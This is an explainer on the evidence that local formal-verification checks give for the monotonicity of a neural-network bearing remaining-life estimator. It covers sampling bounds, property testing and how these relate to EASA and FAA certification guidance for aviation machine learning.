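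The formula assumes independent windows, but the hundreds of windows from a bearing's run resemble each other. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) reports results for networks that include a remaining-life estimator for turbines, using 100 consecutive inputs of 30 time steps each. If each window starts one step after the last, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 time steps, and all 100 come from a stretch of 129 time steps, which has room for only four windows that don't overlap.

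Leaving out overlapping windows makes the checks less dependent on each other, but not fully independent. Two windows recorded weeks apart on one bearing still share its manufacturing flaws, its sensor mounting and often its load. If the estimator passes the check on one, it will probably pass on the other, so the second pass adds less information than the first.

A cautious solution is to count each bearing as one observation, which passes only if all its tested windows pass. With ten bearings, the bound is 26 per cent, however many windows the engineer checked. This bound limits the share of bearings that would have at least one failing window if the engineer tested them in the same way, not the share of windows that would fail. With six bearings, the number in the PHM2012 training set, the bound would be 39 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, an engineer would need 299 bearings, all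 run until they failed.

The effective number of independent tests usually lies between the number of bearings and the number of windows. If 1,000 windows come from ten bearings and results within a bearing are only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.1, a standard rule of thumb from survey statistics treats them as about 92 independent windows, which gives a bound of roughly 3 per cent. But when every window passes, the engineer can't estimate the correlation, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The 3 per cent bound would therefore depend on an assumed correlation that the test results can't support.

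### When the test windows differ from service

Sampling also fails if the test windows come from different conditions than the estimator will be used in. The toy network, for example, violates monotonicity only at loads above 0.6.

Suppose the developers test bearings at loads between 0.2 and 0.6, draw 10,000 independent windows, and run both anchored and pairwise checks on them with every possible rise in damage. All the windows pass, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. An operator then puts the bearings on heavier aircraft, so half the windows in service have a load of 0.9, with damage spread evenly from 0 to 1. If damage may rise by up to 0.1, an anchored check at that load fails for every starting damage between 0.675 and 1. About 16 per cent of all windows in service now fail, more than 500 times the bound.

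More tests at moderate load would have lowered the bound further but still missed the fault. The Collins property generator picks its windows at random from the test dataset, so they represent the dataset but not necessarily the fleet. Cofer lists how to judge whether a dataset is complete and representative as an open problem for machine learning in aircraft. In 2022, EASA launched a research project on approving machine-learning applications, with data representativeness as one of its three technical themes.

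A monitor in service can reduce this risk by warning when a window looks unlike the test data. For the toy network, an alarm at loads above 0.6 would keep planners from relying on any of the faulty estimates. Cofer lists such monitors among the available tools. But "unlike" is much harder to define for 400 readings than for one load value.

#### Few windows come from late in life

A random sample of windows can include few from the period when the estimate matters most. If 5 per cent of recorded windows come from the last stretch before failure, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them. If all 1,000 windows pass, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3 per cent overall but 5.8 per cent for late-life windows.

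Engineers can draw more late-life windows and report the result for them separately. But few aircraft records show severe damage, and laboratories often produce such records by running bearings under unusually heavy loads. The extra windows may therefore differ from late-life windows from aircraft bearings.

Checks from healthy windows don't make up for this. A 20 per cent rise from a peak of 0.5 g reaches only 0.6 g, far below the level of a worn bearing. An estimator could respond correctly to every small rise in a healthy bearing but wrongly once the damage is serious.

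#### The share of failures depends on the shift

The size of the permitted rise can change the result a great deal. Imagine an estimator that gives 40 hours over the lower half of the damage range and then jumps to 60 hours for the upper half. If the check lets damage rise by 1 per cent of the range, only windows just below the jump fail, which is 1 per cent of them when damage is evenly spread. If it allows a rise of half the range, every window in the lower half fails. (A ReLU network can't jump, but it can climb this steeply over a very short distance.)

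For other faults, the size of the region hardly affects how often anchored checks fail. In the toy network, the estimate increases gently over a large area. With windows spread evenly over damage and load, 8.1 per cent of anchored checks fail for rises of up to 0.01 and 9.6 per cent for rises of up to 0.2. Pairwise checks on the same regions fail more often, and their failure rate grows from 8.4 to 16 per cent because a larger region is more likely to contain some of the faulty area.

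A claim such as "fewer than 0.3 per cent of windows fail" is incomplete unless it states the form of the check and the size of the shift. Small shifts test the response to changes that a bearing may show between two inspections, while large ones can reveal a jump in the estimate some distance from the test window. Engineers have good reason to run both, as long as most readings in the larger region are plausible.

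### Using smoothness to reach nearby windows

If the estimate can't change quickly, a passed check also limits how the estimate can behave near the test window. Let K be the most the estimate can change per unit of distance between two windows. Suppose the anchored check passes at x, y is an untested window at distance r from x, and the damage indicators of both windows increase by the same permitted amount s.

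1. The estimate for y + s is at most Kr higher than the estimate for x + s.
2. Because the check at x passed, the estimate for x + s is no higher than the estimate for x.
3. The estimate for x is at most Kr higher than the estimate for y.

Together, these mean that raising the indicators of y can increase its estimate by at most 2Kr. The argument can never prove strict monotonicity at an untested window, but it can show that any increase stays within a tolerance. In the toy network, K is about 82 hours per unit, so with a tolerance of 2 hours, each passed check covers windows within a distance of about 0.012. A grid of 3,481 test points would cover the whole square of damage and load, and a verifier could run that many small checks quickly. Some checks would fail because the toy network has a fault.

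The number of test points grows very fast with the number of inputs. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which concerns safety conditions for control systems, gives the grid needed to leave no point further than ε from a sample. With n inputs, the spacing must be 2ε/√n. If every input ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the grid has this many points:

| Number of inputs | Spacing | Grid points |
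|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.063 | about 1 trillion |
| 400 | 0.01 | 10⁸⁰⁰ |

The spacing shrinks because small differences add up over the inputs. A window that differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.005 in each of 400 readings is already 0.1 away in Euclidean distance.

Loose bounds on K make this worse. Polo-Molina and colleagues note that computing K exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks, so verifiers have to use an upper bound. If the bound is ten times too high, each check covers a tenth of the distance, and the grid needs about 10ⁿ times as many points. With 400 inputs, even a bound that is 1 per cent too high multiplies the number of points by more than 50.

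Cofer also mentions bounding a network's output between training points by analysing its gradients. Cofer adds that, for some simple systems, developers could test the whole operational design domain at high resolution, or round every input to a point in the training set. If the model can receive only a finite list of inputs, checking that it is monotone takes a finite number of comparisons. Ten thousand stored windows form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can check one by one. The rounding would also have to preserve order, or a bearing whose vibration gets worse might have its window rounded to a stored window with less damage.

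#### Combining smoothness with sampling

The 2025 control paper also uses random samples in place of a full grid. The samples give an upper bound on the share of the space that still violates a condition. The radius of the largest ball that could fit inside a region of that size limits how far any point can be from one that meets the condition. Smoothness then limits how much the checked quantity can change over that distance.

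Local checks on a random sample work well with two inputs. If 1,000 windows drawn uniformly at random from the whole range all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that failing windows make up less than 0.3 per cent of the range. A square of that size is only 5.5 per cent as wide as the range. With 400 inputs, a box that fills 0.3 per cent of the range can be 98.6 per cent as wide as the range on every axis. A fault could therefore span nearly the full range of every reading, and a smoothness argument would have to extend the results from the tested windows across nearly that whole distance.

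### Comparing random pairs across the range

Researchers in property testing, a field of theoretical computer science, have studied the more modest goal of telling monotone functions from functions that are far from monotone. They define a function's distance from monotonicity as the smallest share of its values that would have to change to make it monotone. In the toy network this distance is 8 per cent. Within the faulty triangle, the estimates for any two windows with the same load are in the wrong order, so at most one estimate per load can stay unchanged.

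Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues (1999), in *Testing Monotonicity*, analysed a very simple test for functions that answer yes or no and whose n inputs are each either low or high:

1. Pick a random combination of inputs and one input to change.
2. Switch that input from low to high, or from high to low.
3. Reject the function if the two answers are in the wrong order. Otherwise, repeat.

They proved that if a function is at distance ε from monotone, at least a share ε/n of all these neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. The function can be made monotone in n rounds, one for each input, by swapping the two values of every pair that is wrongly ordered along that input. This works because sorting along one input never undoes the sorting along earlier inputs. It also never creates more wrongly ordered pairs along another input, and each swap changes two values, so the total number of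 changes is at most twice the number of pairs that were wrong at the start. A function with very few wrongly ordered pairs must therefore be close to monotone.

If a function of 400 inputs is at least 1 per cent away from monotone (ε = 1 per cent), at least one pair in 40,000 is in the wrong order. If 120,000 random pairs all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that the function's distance from monotone is below 1 per cent. This test takes 240,000 runs of the network and doesn't need a verifier.

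Remaining-life estimates are numbers, and readings take many values. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012) proved in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* that the same test works equally well for functions with numerical outputs. When each input has k possible levels, the number of comparisons their method needs is proportional to n·log(k)/ε.

Comparing only neighbouring levels would no longer be enough. If the damage range of the jumping estimator above is divided into 1,024 levels, only one of the 1,023 neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order, although half of all the estimator's values would have to change to make it monotone. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri therefore also compare inputs at doubling distances, from 2, 4 and 8 levels up to half the range. Engineers could choose shifts for local checks in the same way.

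*Property Testing on Product Distributions* (Chakrabarty, Dixit and colleagues, 2014) gives a test that makes at most 100·n·log(k)/ε evaluations for n inputs with k levels each. With 400 readings, 1,024 levels, ε at 1 per cent and the logarithm to base 2, the limit is about 40 million runs of the network. If a function is further than 1 per cent from monotone, the test rejects it at least two times out of three. Running the test three times raises the chance of at least one rejection to more than 96 per cent.

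A planner's rule to replace a bearing when its estimated remaining life drops below 50 hours is a yes-or-no function, and more damage should never turn a yes into a no. Testing such functions for monotonicity takes fewer evaluations. According to *Boolean function monotonicity testing* (2025), the best known method for inputs with two levels needs a number of evaluations that grows roughly as √n instead of n. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) derives a lower bound that is nearly as high, so little improvement is possible.

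#### Why this doesn't certify the network

These results link local comparisons to a global property, which the Collins researchers left open, but the property is only closeness to monotonicity. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri state that the test may give any answer when the distance from monotonicity lies between zero and ε. A network whose violations affect a billionth of the range will normally pass, even though, with 400 inputs at two levels each, that billionth contains more than 10¹¹¹ different windows.

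The test also picks its pairs evenly from the whole range, so it mostly compares unrealistic windows. The windows that a bearing can produce make up a tiny share of that range, so an estimator could be wrong about all of them and still be within 1 per cent of monotone.

Ideally, the test would measure distance by how often windows occur in service. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that this takes no more checks if every input varies independently of the others. But the readings in a bearing's window aren't independent, because high vibration at one time step makes high vibration at the next very likely, and many indicators come from the same signal.

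Without independence, the guarantee can require an infeasible number of evaluations. *A Lower Bound for Distribution-Free Monotonicity Testing* (Halevy and Kushilevitz, 2005) studies testers that can draw samples from an unknown distribution and evaluate the function at any point. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite its result that, for arbitrary distributions over n readings, the number of evaluations must grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ. For 400 readings, that is about 10¹²⁰. This is a worst-case result, and the distribution of bearing windows may be much easier, but researchers would have to identify what makes it easier before they could offer a guarantee.

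### Where local checks are more useful

Local checks start from windows recorded from real bearings, where random pairs from the whole range are least informative. A planner might well meet a failure found there in practice, such as a remaining-life estimate that rises by 20 hours when the bearing's vibration is raised by 5 per cent.

Each local check also covers every permitted rise at once. The tests from property testing compare only two inputs at a time, so they can easily miss a violation that requires several readings to rise together.

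Looking through recorded windows is much weaker than either method. Goldreich and colleagues studied tests that can't choose their inputs and must rely on ordered pairs that occur by chance in a random sample. To detect functions at a small distance ε from monotone, such a test needs on the order of √(2ⁿ/ε) examples, which is about 10⁶² for n = 400 inputs and ε at one in 10,000. A local check doesn't have to find ordered pairs in the data because it creates the second window itself.

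Local checks also let engineers reject a bad estimator with little effort, because one confirmed counterexample is enough, however few or unrepresentative the tested windows are. The problems with dependence and coverage affect only what engineers can conclude from passes. It therefore makes sense to run local checks before spending time on a global proof, and to use the failures to decide where to collect more data.

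### Weighting results by expected use

The estimator's reliability in service depends on how often each condition occurs there, so engineers can sort the test windows by condition and weight the results accordingly. Suppose the checks give these failure rates:

| Condition | Share of use | Checks that fail | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate load, early life | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
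| High load, early life | 15% | 2% | 0.30% |
| Late life | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |

Overall, 0.88 per cent of windows in service would fail the check. Late-life windows contribute more than half of this, although they make up only a twentieth of use. If another operator has high load in 50 per cent of its windows and moderate load in 45 per cent, the same test results give a total of about 1.5 per cent without any new checks. Engineers could also give late-life failures extra weight, because these are more likely to delay an urgent replacement.

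*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies a similar idea to classifiers, using a program that generates realistic inputs instead of the table of conditions. The method slightly changes each generated input many times and records how clearly the right class still outscores the others. It then measures the risk of failure around some of the inputs with a slower, more careful procedure, and fits a linear model that predicts this risk from the quick measurements. It combines the predicted risks for all inputs into one curve.

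For a bearing estimator, the generator would have to simulate wear, load and sensor noise. Developers could then produce as many independent bearings as they liked, rather than only ten. But the result would describe the simulated bearings, which may differ from real ones. If the simulator never produced the dip in vibration that some real bearings show late in life, the checks would never start from a window containing it. Verifiers could at least replace the estimated local risks with proofs or counterexamples, leaving the choice of windows as the main source of uncertainty.

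Weighting can't make up for an untested condition. If 10 per cent of service takes place under such a condition, the test results can't rule out that every check there would fail. Without other evidence about that condition, engineers can't set an upper bound on the total failure rate below 10 per cent, however many windows pass elsewhere.

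## What can this evidence support when a regulator reviews the model?

To approve an aircraft system, EASA expects the developer to write down what a learned model must do and then show that the trained model does it. Collins included monotonicity in its own requirements for its bearing estimator, so local checks can supply part of the evidence that the estimator meets them. How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what happens when the estimate is wrong.

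For conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this doesn't work for a neural network, because people can't interpret its weights or link them to requirements. EASA's replacement is learning assurance, in which the developer follows planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, then shows that the model meets its requirements, including on inputs it was not trained on.

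### What EASA's guidance asks for

EASA sets out the objectives of learning assurance in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems act under human oversight. An estimator whose output a planner reads before booking the work would be Level 1. Four objectives matter most here:

| Objective | What the developer must do |
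|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give a numerical bound on how far performance on unseen data may differ from performance in development |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements, and confirm that the test cases cover all of them |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Verify its robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the domain |

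Monotonicity fits most directly under LM-10, as a requirement on the model's intended behaviour. A developer can reuse the same verifier and test windows for LM-12 by changing the property file.

LM-12 covers the whole domain, but under LM-13 the paper says that formal methods "appear to be limited to local evaluations". EASA suggests meeting LM-12 with a set of verification cases that includes normal inputs as well as edge and corner cases, and it doesn't demand a global proof. A developer who follows the same approach for monotonicity would add checks at high load and late in life.

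LM-04 is harder to meet. One classical bound on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in service is

√((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of independent training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how flexible the model is. If we take d to be 60,000, the number of weights in the smallest Collins network, and δ to be 5 per cent, a million examples give a bound of 0.46. That is useless for an error rate between 0 and 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 200 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and points to bounds from a large test set instead, which don't depend on the model's complexity. The failure-rate bound in the previous section is of this kind.

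The guidance also applies when engineers convert the trained network to run on other hardware. They have to check that the converted network keeps the verified properties, either by getting the same results on the test data or by formal methods. This is another reason to include a tolerance in an anchored check.

### What ForMuLA and MLEAP contributed

EASA and Collins tried formal methods for this purpose in the ForMuLA project, which published its report in April 2023. According to EASA, the project reviewed the available methods and their limitations, looked for efficient ways to apply them to stability and robustness, and identified some that could help developers meet EASA's certification objectives. The project demonstrated the methods on the bearing estimator, which is used for maintenance on the ground.

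The project concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and "compliance with intended behaviours", which includes monotonicity. It deliberately avoided recommending specific tools, so a developer can't cite it as approval of a particular verifier. EASA also listed the tools' limited scalability as a challenge, but the 2026 contest showed that they can now largely handle local checks on networks of this size.

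ForMuLA contributed to MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. One of their three tasks was to evaluate methods for verifying robustness and stability. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) states that it expresses the contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA. The project's test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance for drones, so it offers no direct precedent for a remaining-life estimator.

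One of its findings on data matters for local checks, which can only start from windows in the test dataset. The consortium tried several methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. All gave "fuzzy" information that needed expert analysis, and no single method was enough. A developer who says that the test windows represent the fleet will therefore need several kinds of evidence to defend that judgement.

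### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA had not finished its rules on AI trustworthiness by September 2026. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and contains general specifications, which a second proposal will apply to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, but that as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses or issued the second proposal.

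The technical guidance is also changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, none of which a Collins-type bearing estimator uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, in the meantime, EASA handles early applications through special conditions based on the concept paper's objectives.

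A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is also writing an industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in an annual report dated that month. The committee plans a supporting document for June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. In a 2026 talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large role in assuring learned models on board aircraft.

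Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process more than on the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for the model's characteristics, including its sensitivity, which is how the output changes when an input changes. A monotonicity proof is evidence of this type because it limits the direction of that change and applies to the finished network, however the developer trained it.

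### Why the consequence of an error matters

Aviation engineers assign each piece of software or hardware a design assurance level based on how serious its failure would be. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, and level D is for those with minor effects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept learned models only if they contain no items at level A or B, and the first release of ED-324 will cover only C and D. Under these limits, an estimator whose error could by itself cause the loss of an aircraft could not be approved, however many local checks it passed.

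When maintenance advice is given on the ground, someone usually has time to catch a mistake. In its conference paper, EASA says that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that users can rely on it.

Suppose one airline keeps all its scheduled inspections and uses the bearing estimates only to decide which aircraft to inspect first. If an estimate wrongly rises, a worn bearing waits longer, but no later than its scheduled inspection. A second airline uses the same network and has the same local proofs, but it cancels inspections whenever the estimate is above 200 hours, so the same error could leave the bearing unexamined until it fails. The second airline needs much stronger evidence, especially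 for heavily worn bearings, because the estimate has replaced the inspection that would have caught the error.

A crew in flight can't open the gearbox to check an estimate, but the risk from a wrong one still depends on how they use it. Collins developed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it met the rules. The function was at level D because it only advised the pilot, who made the decision. If a remaining-life estimate led a crew to continue a flight or shut down an engine, the level could be much higher. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a learned system at level A.

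Cofer outlines how the evidence could increase with the assurance level. For a level D function, developers could treat the network as a black box, test it against its requirements, and describe its operational design domain, data and basic architecture. At higher levels, they would also have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer considers this feasible for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but not yet for complex ones. A window of 400 readings is far more than a few inputs, so a developer aiming at a higher level might do better with a smaller network or one that is monotone by construction.

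### How to word the claim

Suppose a developer has run anchored checks on 1,000 test windows from ten bearings, and the verifier has proved all of them. The developer could defend this claim:

> For version 2.1 of the network and each of the 1,000 listed test windows, raising any or all of the 40 vibration readings by up to 10 per cent while holding every other reading fixed never raises the estimate by more than one minute.

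A reviewer has everything needed to repeat the checks. Any windows whose checks ended without a verdict would go in a separate list.

The following claim goes too far:

> Formal verification shows that the estimate falls whenever a bearing's damage grows.

The verifier checked only the regions around 1,000 windows, and even there an anchored check can miss a dip followed by a recovery. An estimate that never changed would also pass. The claim also substitutes damage for vibration, and the developer has to support that step with engineering evidence about the bearing.

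The defensible claim isn't enough to show how the estimator will behave across the operational design domain. The developer also needs evidence that the windows represent that domain, and ten bearings give only the loose 26 per cent bound from the previous section.

The version number matters because the proofs apply to one set of weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that earlier certification does not carry over automatically when the hardware or software platform changes, and that such a change requires an analysis of which objectives the developer must reassess.

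### What to do about a counterexample

Suppose one check fails, as it does for the toy network at damage 0.7 and load 0.95, where the estimate rises by two hours. The engineer first confirms the failure by running the network on both the test window and the counterexample. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on how the engineer then responds.

Bearing specialists may review the input and conclude that no machine could produce the more damaged window. The check has still failed as written, but the developer can exclude such windows with a general rule, such as a limit on how fast readings may change, and run the check again. Proofs for other windows still hold, because a proof for a region covers every part of it.

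Engineers should be careful about dismissing inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Cofer describes an analysis of a collision-avoidance network in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. That input matters because the system is meant to avoid close encounters, even if the input may look extreme. LM-13 also calls for tests outside the domain, so an input that no healthy sensor would produce may still matter.

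When inputs expose a fault in the network, EASA suggests adding similar inputs to the training data and retraining. This may remove the fault, but it also changes the weights, so none of the earlier proofs apply to the new network. The developer has to repeat the accuracy, stability and monotonicity checks, and computing time is a small part of that effort.

The test data are harder to replace. EASA warns that retraining after verification may invalidate the test dataset and require a new, independent one. If the developer adds altered windows from a test bearing to the training data, that bearing no longer provides an independent test. Choosing among several retrained networks by their test results also makes those results look too good, even if no test window enters the training data. A developer with few run-to-failure recordings could reserve some bearings for finding counterexamples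 and keep the rest untouched until the final check.

The developer could restrict the operating domain of the toy network to loads up to 0.6, where it is monotone. The weights stay the same and every proof inside the new domain remains valid, but the statistical evidence gets weaker. If 300 of the 1,000 windows had higher loads, only 700 remain, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.30 to 0.43 per cent even if the windows are independent and all 700 pass. If the developer chose the new limit by looking at which windows failed, they need a fresh sample to calculate the bound. The developer also has to reassess whether the data represent the smaller domain, and operators need another way to plan maintenance for heavily loaded bearings.

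The developer could **add a run-time check**, using the load alarm from the previous section to reject a window and request an inspection instead. Cofer describes a more elaborate version for collision avoidance, in which a monitor compared the neural network's planned path with one from a backup planner and chose between them. The team also tested it with a deliberately defective network. A run-time check doesn't change the network, so the existing proofs still hold and the counterexample remains a fault. The safety claim would cover the network and the monitor together, so the developer would have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them. Frequent false alarms could also lead maintenance planners to ignore the alarm.

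The developer can revise the requirement if the network is right and the requirement is wrong, as when a bearing's vibration dips late in life. If the new requirement is weaker, the earlier passes still hold. Raising the tolerance from one minute to two hours would let the failed window pass without affecting any other proof, but the safety assessment would have to accept a two-hour rise in the estimate. If the developer adds another reading to the list of damage indicators, the old proofs cover only cases in which that reading stays fixed, so the verifier has to check the larger regions.

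If developers change a requirement after a failed check, a reviewer will want a reason that doesn't depend on that check. EASA raises a similar concern about tests of whether data are representative. It tells developers to set their requirements before choosing a technique, so that they don't justify a result after the fact. Recordings from other bearings that show the same dip in vibration would be good support for a new requirement.
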